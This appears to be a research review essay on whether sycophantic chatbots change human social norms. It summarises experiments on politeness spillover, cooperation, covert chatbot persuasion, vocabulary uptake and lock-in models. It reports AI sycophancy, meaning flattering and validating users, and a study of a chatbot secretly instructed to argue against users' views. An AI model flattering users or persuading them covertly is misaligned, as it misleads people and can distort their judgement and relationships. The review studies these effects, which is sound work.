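A chatbot can affect norms without expressing any opinion about them. Suppose the guest who left the party early asks a chatbot to help write an apology to the host. The guest types "shorter", then "warmer", then "again", and gets a new draft and a cheerful reply each time. A friend helping with the apology would expect a "please" and might object to the third demand. After many conversations like this, the guest might start giving friends orders too, or start to find them slow and touchy by comparison.

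Psychologists call it spillover when people carry a habit or expectation from one setting into another. This can happen even if users don't infer what other people think from a chatbot's answers. Spillover could still change norms, since people learn what is normal partly from how others treat them. If enough users became more demanding, people who never use chatbots would meet more demanding behaviour and might come to see it as normal.

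### The norm leakage proposal

The fullest statement of this idea comes from Gu, Chen and colleagues, in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, published in Communications Psychology in 2026. They call the carryover "norm leakage" and describe it roughly as follows:

1. Users give chatbots terse commands, since courtesy takes effort and a chatbot can't be offended.
2. The chatbot complies anyway, often with flattery, so users never have to explain themselves or apologise.
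3. With repetition, the terse style becomes a habit.
4. The habit carries over to people, whom users then address more demandingly and judge more harshly.

Sycophancy would strengthen the process, because an agreeable chatbot rewards bluntness more reliably than one that sometimes objects. Training on users' ratings may then make chatbots even more agreeable.

The article contains no new data. It relies partly on research outside AI, such as the finding that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. Habits are more likely to carry over when two settings seem alike, and a conversation with a chatbot now looks a lot like one with a person. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the habit might stay confined to chatbots and that some users may practise patience with them instead. They also note that messaging apps already favoured short, direct messages.

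### Whether bluntness pays

People seem to be blunter with chatbots than with each other. Gu and colleagues cite research in which users wrote to chatbots in more direct, command-like language than they use with people, with less hedging and politeness.

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, tested this by having participants spend two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a photo with a partner. Some participants believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex. In both conditions the partner was GPT-4, with slightly different instructions. Participants who thought their partner was an AI were about half a standard deviation more demanding, but not significantly less polite.

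There is less evidence for the habit-forming steps. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness fell faster over a session with an AI than with another person. A decline within one session doesn't show that a habit formed. It could have happened because compliant answers rewarded bluntness, or because people stopped bothering with courtesies that nobody would appreciate.

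There is even some evidence that a neutral tone gets worse results. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had American supervisors ask GPT-4o to improve a public statement while expressing praise, anger, blame or no emotion. Raters who didn't know which tone a participant had used scored the improvement on a five-point scale. The average was 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger, 3.32 after blame and 2.84 after neutral requests, though the difference between blame and neutral could be due to chance. But users who never try praise won't notice what it would have achieved, and leaving it out rewards them with less typing.

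Chatbots don't always comply smoothly, either, and many users have to put some work into repairing the conversation. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to classify 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. They found some form of friction in 49.7% of the conversations, and users tried to recover from it in 78.7% of the conversations where it occurred.

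### Harsher judgements after talking to an AI

Researchers have tested the carryover to people more than any other step. In a study by Tey and colleagues, participants wrote their own captions and then rated one by "Taylor", supposedly another participant, which read "Im bearly full!" Those who had worked with the supposed AI rated it 0.24 standard deviations lower. A randomly chosen person from that group would rate the caption lower than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57% of the time.

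The result held up in a second experiment, and the two experiments recruited 1,261 people in total. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations when participants thought Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when they thought only the researchers would, so participants were not just being less tactful towards Taylor. The AI group had not got used to better captions either, since 946 other people found the captions from both groups equally funny. The two groups were also equally likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot.

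Tey and colleagues had no group that worked alone, so the difference may have arisen because working with "Alex" made people kinder, not because working with the AI made them harsher. The experiments also can't show that compliance was the cause, because both groups had the same model as a partner. The effect appeared after less than three minutes and didn't depend on how much experience participants had with chatbots, so it looks more like a passing frame of mind than a habit built up over months.

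Bernays and colleagues found that the tone people use with a chatbot can carry over to how they treat other people too. After working on tasks with ChatGPT, participants replied to an email from a subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile replies than those who had praised it, with average hostility ratings of 2.08 and 1.21. The experiment had only 151 replies across all four tones, and the difference could mean that blaming made people more hostile, that praising made them less hostile, or both. The researchers had told participants which tone to use with ChatGPT, and some may simply have kept using it in the email.

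### Cooperation after playing with bots

In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) studied cooperation rather than conversation. Their 4,171 American participants played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates.

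Each participant played ten rounds with a computer program, which the researchers described as either a bot or a person. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the participant's last move ("tit for tat"). Participants then played ten rounds with a real person. The table shows how the first partner affected the odds of cooperating with the second.

| First partner | Odds of later cooperation, experiment 1 | Odds of later cooperation, experiment 2 |
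|---|---|---|
| "Bot" rather than "person" | × 0.48 | × 0.74 |
| Tit for tat rather than random | × 3.11 | × 1.93 |
| Always cooperated rather than random | × 1.86 | × 1.60 |
| Always defected rather than random | similar at first, lower from round 3 | similar at first, lower from round 4 |

Multiplying the odds by 0.74 lowers a 50% chance of cooperating to about 43%. Suspicion may explain part of the effect of the "bot" description in the first experiment, because participants who had played a "bot" were more likely to doubt that their next partner was real. That difference disappeared in the second experiment, but a smaller effect on cooperation remained. Participants also reported less empathy for a "bot" before the game, which statistically explained part of their lower cooperation later.

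How the program played mattered about as much whether participants thought it was a bot or a person, so people can evidently learn from a machine's behaviour what to expect from the next human. Norm leakage is about machines that comply, and the nearest equivalent here is the bot that always cooperated. Participants exploited it, cooperating with it less than with a "person" who played the same way. Its cooperation still made them more cooperative afterwards than a random partner's play did. In the second experiment the two effects roughly cancelled out (0.74 × 1.60 is about 1.2), and the benefit of a cooperative partner faded within a few rounds. These programs didn't talk, so the comparison with a chatbot is loose, but a compliant machine doesn't seem bound to make people selfish.

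Unfair treatment by an AI may also weaken the enforcement of norms. Gu and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which people became less willing to punish an unrelated person's wrongdoing after an AI had treated them unfairly. A norm that depends on disapproval could then weaken even if everyone still believed in it.

### Picking up a chatbot's manner

Users might imitate an agreeable chatbot rather than learn to order people about. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 participants discussed whether economic growth helps the environment with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or presented both sides. They then discussed the same question by text for about ten minutes with a person working for the researchers, who followed a script and disagreed with every participant.

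Participants used agreeing phrases, such as "You make a good point", in 49% of exchanges with this person if their chatbot had agreed with them, 39% if it had been balanced and 31% if it had opposed them. Open disagreement was rare in all three groups. Only the agreeing and opposing groups differed significantly, and even that result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated 502 exchanges as independent although each participant contributed about six of them.

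This result is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the norm leakage proposal, but the two are compatible. Someone can be gracious in a debate and still demanding when they want a document rewritten, and participants in this study had no reason to give anybody orders.

The chatbots also seem to have affected what people looked for in a partner. Participants who liked their partner mostly praised friendliness and understanding if they had used the agreeing or balanced chatbot, but mostly praised the reasoning if they had used the opposing one, although the arguments came from the same script.

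### A higher standard for friends and family

An agreeable chatbot may also change how much understanding users expect from the people close to them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans. In one, 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable version. These participants were more likely than the rest to say their chosen version had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version more often valued its objectivity.

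People mainly look for this kind of understanding from those close to them. In another of the studies, participants rated emotional support and validation as much more important in a conversation with a close friend or relative than in one with an AI. For practical advice, their ratings did not clearly differ between the two.

A third study tested whether such support from a chatbot affects the next conversation with a person. After discussing a problem with either the agreeable or the neutral version, 592 participants thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had talked to the agreeable version expected to need more effort to make this person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). Both effects were larger for friends and family than for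 romantic partners.

Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship. On a seven-point scale, users of the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. Users of the agreeable version spent no less time with other people and didn't feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

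One possible explanation is that flattered users had come to blame the people they were quarrelling with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had found that users were less willing to repair a conflict after a chatbot approved of their behaviour than after it blamed them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the explanation with another 1,099 people and found that participants didn't blame the other person more after one conversation with the agreeable version than after one with the neutral version.

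The study also had a group without a chatbot, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, and satisfaction was measured in the weekly ones. The results therefore show that an agreeable chatbot left people less satisfied than a neutral one, but they do not show whether it left people less satisfied than having no chatbot. The neutral version was also unusual, because a second step removed any validating language from its replies.

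These studies come closest to showing that agreeable answers, as opposed to AI in general, change what people expect of each other. But participants in the third study described a conversation with one particular person, and the researchers didn't ask how patiently people usually listen or should listen. Someone who finds their sister less patient than a chatbot may still know that she is as patient as anyone else.

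### What people find acceptable to seek from a chatbot

Norms about using chatbots may also be changing. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Before and after, participants rated how acceptable it is for people to use chatbots in various ways. Average acceptance rose by 0.17 points for seeking advice, 0.45 for seeking care, 0.47 for seeking friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information.

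These ratings are participants' own opinions, not their beliefs about the injunctive norm. A participant could become comfortable confiding in a chatbot and still expect friends to find it odd.

Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, which also limits what it can show about the cause. The chatbot had no information about the participants in one group, summaries of their earlier conversations in another, and a profile based on a questionnaire in the third. The increases could have come from the conversations, from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. About 10% of those who began the study dropped out, and they may have liked the conversations less.

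The groups do allow a comparison between personalised and ordinary chatbots, and personalisation seems to have kept acceptance slightly lower. Acceptance of seeking advice ended 0.22 points lower with the memory-based chatbot than with the ordinary one, and 0.15 points lower with the questionnaire-based one. Acceptance of friendship and of sharing intimate information didn't differ significantly. However, the personalised chatbots also had different instructions from the start, which may account for some of the difference. Participants were already less inclined to take the memory-based chatbot's advice on the first day, before it had stored any information about them.

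Akbulut and colleagues also asked how comfortable participants would be asking other people for advice. Comfort fell in the ordinary and memory-based groups but not in the questionnaire-based group. By the end, the questionnaire-based group was significantly more comfortable asking experts than the ordinary group was. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of personal data seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser.

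### Why the habits may not carry over

In groups, it may hardly matter whether one member is a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The total was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to its contributor.

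Mutzner and colleagues told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a person. Contributions were nearly the same in both conditions, and the researchers estimate that any true difference is unlikely to exceed about 4 tokens. They also measured beliefs about norms, which most spillover experiments don't. Participants guessed how much the others had contributed and how much the group expected them to contribute, and neither belief differed noticeably between conditions. Their choices in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma afterwards didn't differ noticeably either.

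However, participants in this experiment learned only the group's total, so they could barely tell what the bot was doing, and it made no significant difference whether the bot contributed everything or nothing. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, by contrast, the bot was the only partner and participants responded to its every move. The test of carryover was also weak. With 236 people making one choice each, it would probably have missed a drop from 50% to 43%, like the one in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment.

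People also apply different standards to machines, which could keep habits learned with chatbots from spreading to how they treat people. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used Krupka and Weber's method with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. British participants rated ways of dividing £10 with a stranger when either a person or a language model acting for that person made the decision. They rated an equal split most appropriate in both cases, but rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower when the model had chosen them. Giving the stranger £4, for example, scored 0.21 lower on a scale from −1 to 1.

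In the American experiment, the other player could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Participants found it more appropriate to reject a language model's offer than a person's, but only when the offer gave the other player more than half. When the model rejected an offer, they judged it about the same as a person. People seem to judge machines more strictly than people for how they divide money, but not for rejecting offers to enforce fairness.

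These ratings are about how a machine should behave, but norm leakage depends more on how people think they should treat a machine. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants decided whether to give a token to someone after seeing whether that person had helped another player. They gave to 22% of people who had refused to help a bot and 16% of those who had refused to help a person, so they apparently saw selfishness towards a bot as a smaller offence.

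Thinking that orders are fine for chatbots but rude to friends may not be enough to stop someone from carrying the habit over. Tey and colleagues' participants believed Taylor was a person and were still harsher after working with an AI. People who see chatbots as human may be more likely to carry habits over. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants talked to a companion chatbot daily for 21 days. Those who attributed more humanlike qualities to it were more likely to say it had affected their relationships with family and friends. They also tended to want company more, which could explain part of the link.

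Gu and colleagues recommend making chatbots harder to confuse with people, for example by giving them voices that don't sound human. But *No Universal Courtesy* reports an experiment in which a humanlike avatar slowed the decline in politeness. A more machine-like chatbot might therefore make users blunter with it but less likely to treat people the same way.

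## How long the effects last and whether they spread

Most experiments with chatbots measure people's views within minutes of a conversation, but norms usually change over years and across whole groups. Chatbots might still change norms, because a daily user reads thousands of replies a year, and slight pushes in the same direction could add up without the user noticing.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

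Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this idea on 3,160 registered voters from three American states. They built their own chatbot service and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot argued in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the ordinary version, and 632 of them were due to have one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

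Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The true effect of the covert argument could easily be zero, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

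The effect was small partly because conversations rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service halfway through. But this doesn't fully explain the small effect, because even among participants who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

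The effect didn't grow from week to week either. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for arguments encountered more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but showed no larger effect. This is weak evidence, because the overall effect was so small that the experiment could hardly have detected a doubling. The effect may also have faded. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before. These people weren't randomly selected, so the difference may have other causes.

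Some participants noticed a problem. Participants who used the covert version rated the service as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

These results count against the idea that occasional hints accumulate, but a sycophantic chatbot agrees often. Participants met the argument in only two or three conversations on average, while someone who often asks about their own conduct could meet agreement in nearly every conversation. The comparison group also used an ordinary chatbot, so the experiment couldn't detect the effects of any lean it already had. Velez and colleagues asked participants for their own opinions of a basic income, not how many Americans support it. Beliefs about the policy's popularity might have moved even less, because a sentence in favour of it is weak evidence that it is popular, though a sentence such as "many people now support this" might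 have moved them more.

### Effects after a few weeks

Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small. They did follow up a separate test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Participants whose chatbot presented social media favourably were 0.168 standard deviations more positive about it afterwards than those who got a balanced account. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101, about 60% of its original size.

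*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. When the researchers instructed the AI to strengthen participants' views instead, they found no evidence that it did. This conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' finding that affirming chatbots made people more certain, so it isn't clear that agreement has a lasting effect on confidence.

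Even fewer studies have followed up on changes in beliefs about other people. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with partisan chatbots, only one change in beliefs about the parties was still clearly detectable after at least four weeks. Akbulut and colleagues' study of daily conversations lasted five days and measured participants' own views of what is acceptable.

### How many people ask

An effect that fades can still matter if enough people renew it by using chatbots regularly. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. They report that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had sought political information from a chatbot in the week before the election. The figure seems to depend on the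 wording of the question, because only 9% of respondents named chatbots when asked about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% who named television.

Of the respondents who had used chatbots for political information, 62% considered them politically neutral, but the survey didn't measure whether these respondents took the chatbots' answers as a sign of what other voters thought.

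Political questions also make up a small part of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. According to that analysis, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and around 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. Many people can therefore ask a chatbot about politics at some point without any of them getting political answers regularly. Comparable figures for questions about manners or personal conduct would be more useful here.

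Luettgau and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,858 people, who rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 before and after researching two of these topics. In the first experiment, participants used either a chatbot or internet search. Both methods increased belief in true statements relative to false ones by about the same amount, although the estimates are also consistent with a difference of up to about half that increase.

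Researching the issues also moved participants towards progressive views, again about equally whether they used a chatbot or search. Without the search group, this change would have looked like an effect of chatbots. A second experiment found no detectable difference between an ordinary chatbot and versions instructed to be sycophantic or persuasive. Because participants were looking up facts, the results are reassuring about knowledge of public issues but provide much less evidence about quarrels, where there is often no fact to look up.

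### Chatbots' favourite words

The best evidence that chatbots affect people outside the conversation concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in speech, where people can't paste in a chatbot's text. The current version of their study covers 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts, some as recent as April 2026. They compared each word with a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT didn't favour and that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

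Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this comparison predicted. It then fell to 15% below the prediction, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predicted levels. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

Yakura and colleagues also tested directly whether a chatbot's word choices change people's own. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. People can evidently pick up a chatbot's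 words without realising it, but a three-minute delay is too short to show a lasting habit.

Later studies found smaller or more mixed changes:

- Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, examined 22 million words from science and technology podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common. Five of the increases were statistically significant.
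- *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that such words became 15% more common in news writing on average, while comparable words became 4.5% less common. In eight of the languages the AI-associated words declined.
- *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found changes in slightly over a thousand words in scientific papers, too few to alter the overall vocabulary much.

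These changes have several possible causes. Journalists and scientists may be publishing text that a chatbot wrote or edited. Podcast speakers may have picked up a word from an article rather than from a chatbot, or begun discussing different subjects. For instance, "align" rose significantly in the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, perhaps partly because people on technology podcasts now talk more about aligning AI with human values. Yakura and colleagues accounted for general trends in speech by comparing with other words, and they found no similar rise when they repeated the analysis using dates before ChatGPT's release. Their study therefore provides the strongest evidence about cause among these studies.

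Even so, a person can start saying "meticulous" without changing their mind about what others do or approve of. People repeat words automatically, and they can say "mug" without believing that most people do. The decline of "delve" may have more to do with norms. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, although newer models also use it less. If speakers avoided it because they expected others to look down on it, they were following an injunctive norm, but one that discouraged them from talking like the chatbot.

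### Whether expressed views have narrowed

A narrower range of published opinions could affect norms more directly than a new word. Chatbots do offer a narrower range of arguments than human writers. *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments in New York Times debates appeared only once within a debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. These figures describe what models write, which affects norms only if people publish or adopt those arguments.

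In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them. A neutral essay also doesn't prove that its writer became neutral, let alone that the writer thinks most people are neutral.

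Evidence from outside the laboratory is even weaker. In August 2026, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. He withdrew the finding in November. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) explains that his measure gave longer comments higher similarity scores regardless of their topic. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, which made them look increasingly diverse. When the shrinking slowed, so did the apparent growth in diversity, and Liu had originally attributed this slowdown to ChatGPT.

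In a collection of six million comments, the difference between the two camps disappeared once he compared only comments of similar length. The release date also stood out no more than most of the roughly 2,000 other dates he tried. Left-wing and right-wing comments did become more alike, but they did so between 2019 and 2022. Someone who compared only 2019 with 2025 could easily have attributed the change to chatbots.

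*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) does report changes on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. Neutral users and the most left-leaning conservatives moved towards liberal positions, and hostility fell. The study measured political position rather than similarity, so Liu's null result doesn't refute it. But ChatGPT came out three weeks after the American midterm elections, and the end of the campaign could also have reduced hostility.

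### A simple model of perceived support

A little arithmetic shows how a chatbot's lean might affect what people believe about others, and when the effect would grow. Suppose people estimate support for a view by combining what they see among other people with what they infer from chatbots:

perceived support = (1 − *w*) × share seen among people + *w* × share implied by chatbots

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to chatbots when estimating support for a view, and 1 − *w* is the weight they give to the people they hear from. If 60% of those people support the view, the chatbot's answers imply that everyone does, and *w* is 0.1, the person's estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. They overestimate support by 4 percentage points.

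The estimate stays at 64% no matter how many months this continues, because neither source changes. Repetition increases the error only if it makes people give chatbots more weight or changes what they see among other people. Nobody seems to have measured *w* for a social norm, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

If the chatbot instead mirrors each user, supporters of the view hear that everyone agrees with them and still estimate 64%. Opponents hear that nobody supports the view, so they estimate 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 54%. Since 60% of people are supporters, the average estimate is 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 54% = 60%, which is correct, even though the two sides' estimates are now 10 points apart.

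### When people keep unpopular views to themselves

The opinions people hear from others can also change, because some people speak up only when they think their view is common. In the earlier example of a chatbot that always endorses the majority view, some opponents will go quiet if they overestimate support for that view. Supporters will then make up a larger share of those who still speak, and everyone who listens to them will raise their estimate of support again.

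To put numbers on this, let *k* be how far the share of supporters among the voices people hear rises, in percentage points, for each point by which people overestimate support. Perceived support then settles at

0.6 + 0.04 / (1 − 0.9*k*)

| How strongly speaking up depends on perceived support (*k*) | Share of supporters among the voices people hear | Perceived support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone speaks regardless) | 60% | 64% |
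| 0.5 | 64% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With *k* at 0.5, about six of every 40 opponents end up silent, and the error grows from 4 points to 7. With *k* at 1, every opponent eventually falls silent, although 40% of people still privately oppose the view. Such an extreme case of pluralistic ignorance is unlikely in practice, because some opponents of almost any view will speak up however unpopular they feel.

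In this example a mirroring chatbot has no such effect. Opponents believe that only 54% of people disagree with them, so they have less reason to keep quiet than if they knew the true figure. If people in a minority had already fallen silent, a chatbot that agreed with them might even encourage them to speak up, though it would exaggerate how many people shared their view.

The amplification can also work through people's actual opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled what happens when AI edits people's posts. In their simulations on a real network of Twitter users, average opinion ultimately shifted by up to 8.9 times the average change that the AI's editing would make to people's initial opinions.

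### If everyone judged as a chatbot does

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, ask what would happen if people adopted chatbots' moral judgements. They gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps another or refuses to, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all the models judged helping a person of good reputation to be good and refusing to be bad. Their judgements differed on how to treat people with bad reputations.

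The researchers then simulated a population of 100 in which helpers give up something and the person they help gains five times as much. People could always help, never help or help only those with good reputations, and they tended to copy whichever strategy brought the largest gains. Everyone judged everyone else by the same rule. The table shows how common helping became under four rules from earlier research, all of which approve of helping good people and disapprove of refusing to help them.

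| Rule | Helping a person of bad reputation | Refusing to help that person | How often people helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models' judgements fell between image score and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern-judging, the most successful rule. But these figures apply when everyone agrees about who has a bad reputation. When people kept their own opinions of each other, cooperation under Llama's rule fell almost to zero. Someone who refuses to help a person they consider bad will look bad to anyone who considers that person good, and such disagreements multiply.

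These simulations show that small differences in how models judge people could matter a great deal if everyone adopted the models' judgements. But they assume that everyone would, which is the most doubtful part of the claim. Real people would also mix a chatbot's judgements with their own and other people's, and they would use different chatbots.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots also learn from their users, which could create a loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop can lock a whole population into a false belief. In the paper's model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, which could be the share of people who approve of something. At each step, everyone makes their own noisy observation. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, and people combine that with what they have observed.

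The trouble is that people take the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier. They count their own beliefs twice and report them back with more confidence, and the AI then passes that confidence on to everyone. Qiu and colleagues prove that the population fails to settle on the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.05, the product is 0.5 and everyone eventually finds the truth. If people trust the AI four times as much, it is 2, and early errors grow faster than new observations can correct them.

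With millions of users, the condition seems almost certain to hold if the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the population grows. If the AI instead divides a total trust of 1 equally among its users, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out communication between people, so they can check the AI only against their own observations, whereas real people can compare observations with friends.

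Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and users of a public website. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed over time for GPT-4 but widened for GPT-3.5. It also tended to start narrowing when new versions of the models came out. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested narrowing after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

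People may have started using the models for different tasks, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The messages show what people brought up with a chatbot, which is a poor guide to what they believed and an even poorer one to what they thought others believed. In a separate simulation with no human participants, 100 language-model agents converged on extreme opinions after repeatedly consulting an AI authority.

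### Conventions among chatbots alone

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, also studied groups made up only of language models. In each round, randomly paired agents picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Groups of 24 settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, although no agent knew it belonged to a group.

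This shows that models can develop a convention among themselves, but it isn't evidence about how people form norms with chatbots. No people took part, and Ashery and colleagues state that they don't treat the models as stand-ins for people. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, remembered at most their last five rounds and were explicitly rewarded for matching. None had a private objection to the winning letter or a lifetime of experience with other letters. A guest deciding whether to leave a party early may privately object to the prevailing norm and have a lifetime of experience with other norms, and the chatbots' convention couldn't affect the guest's decision unless the guest learned of it.
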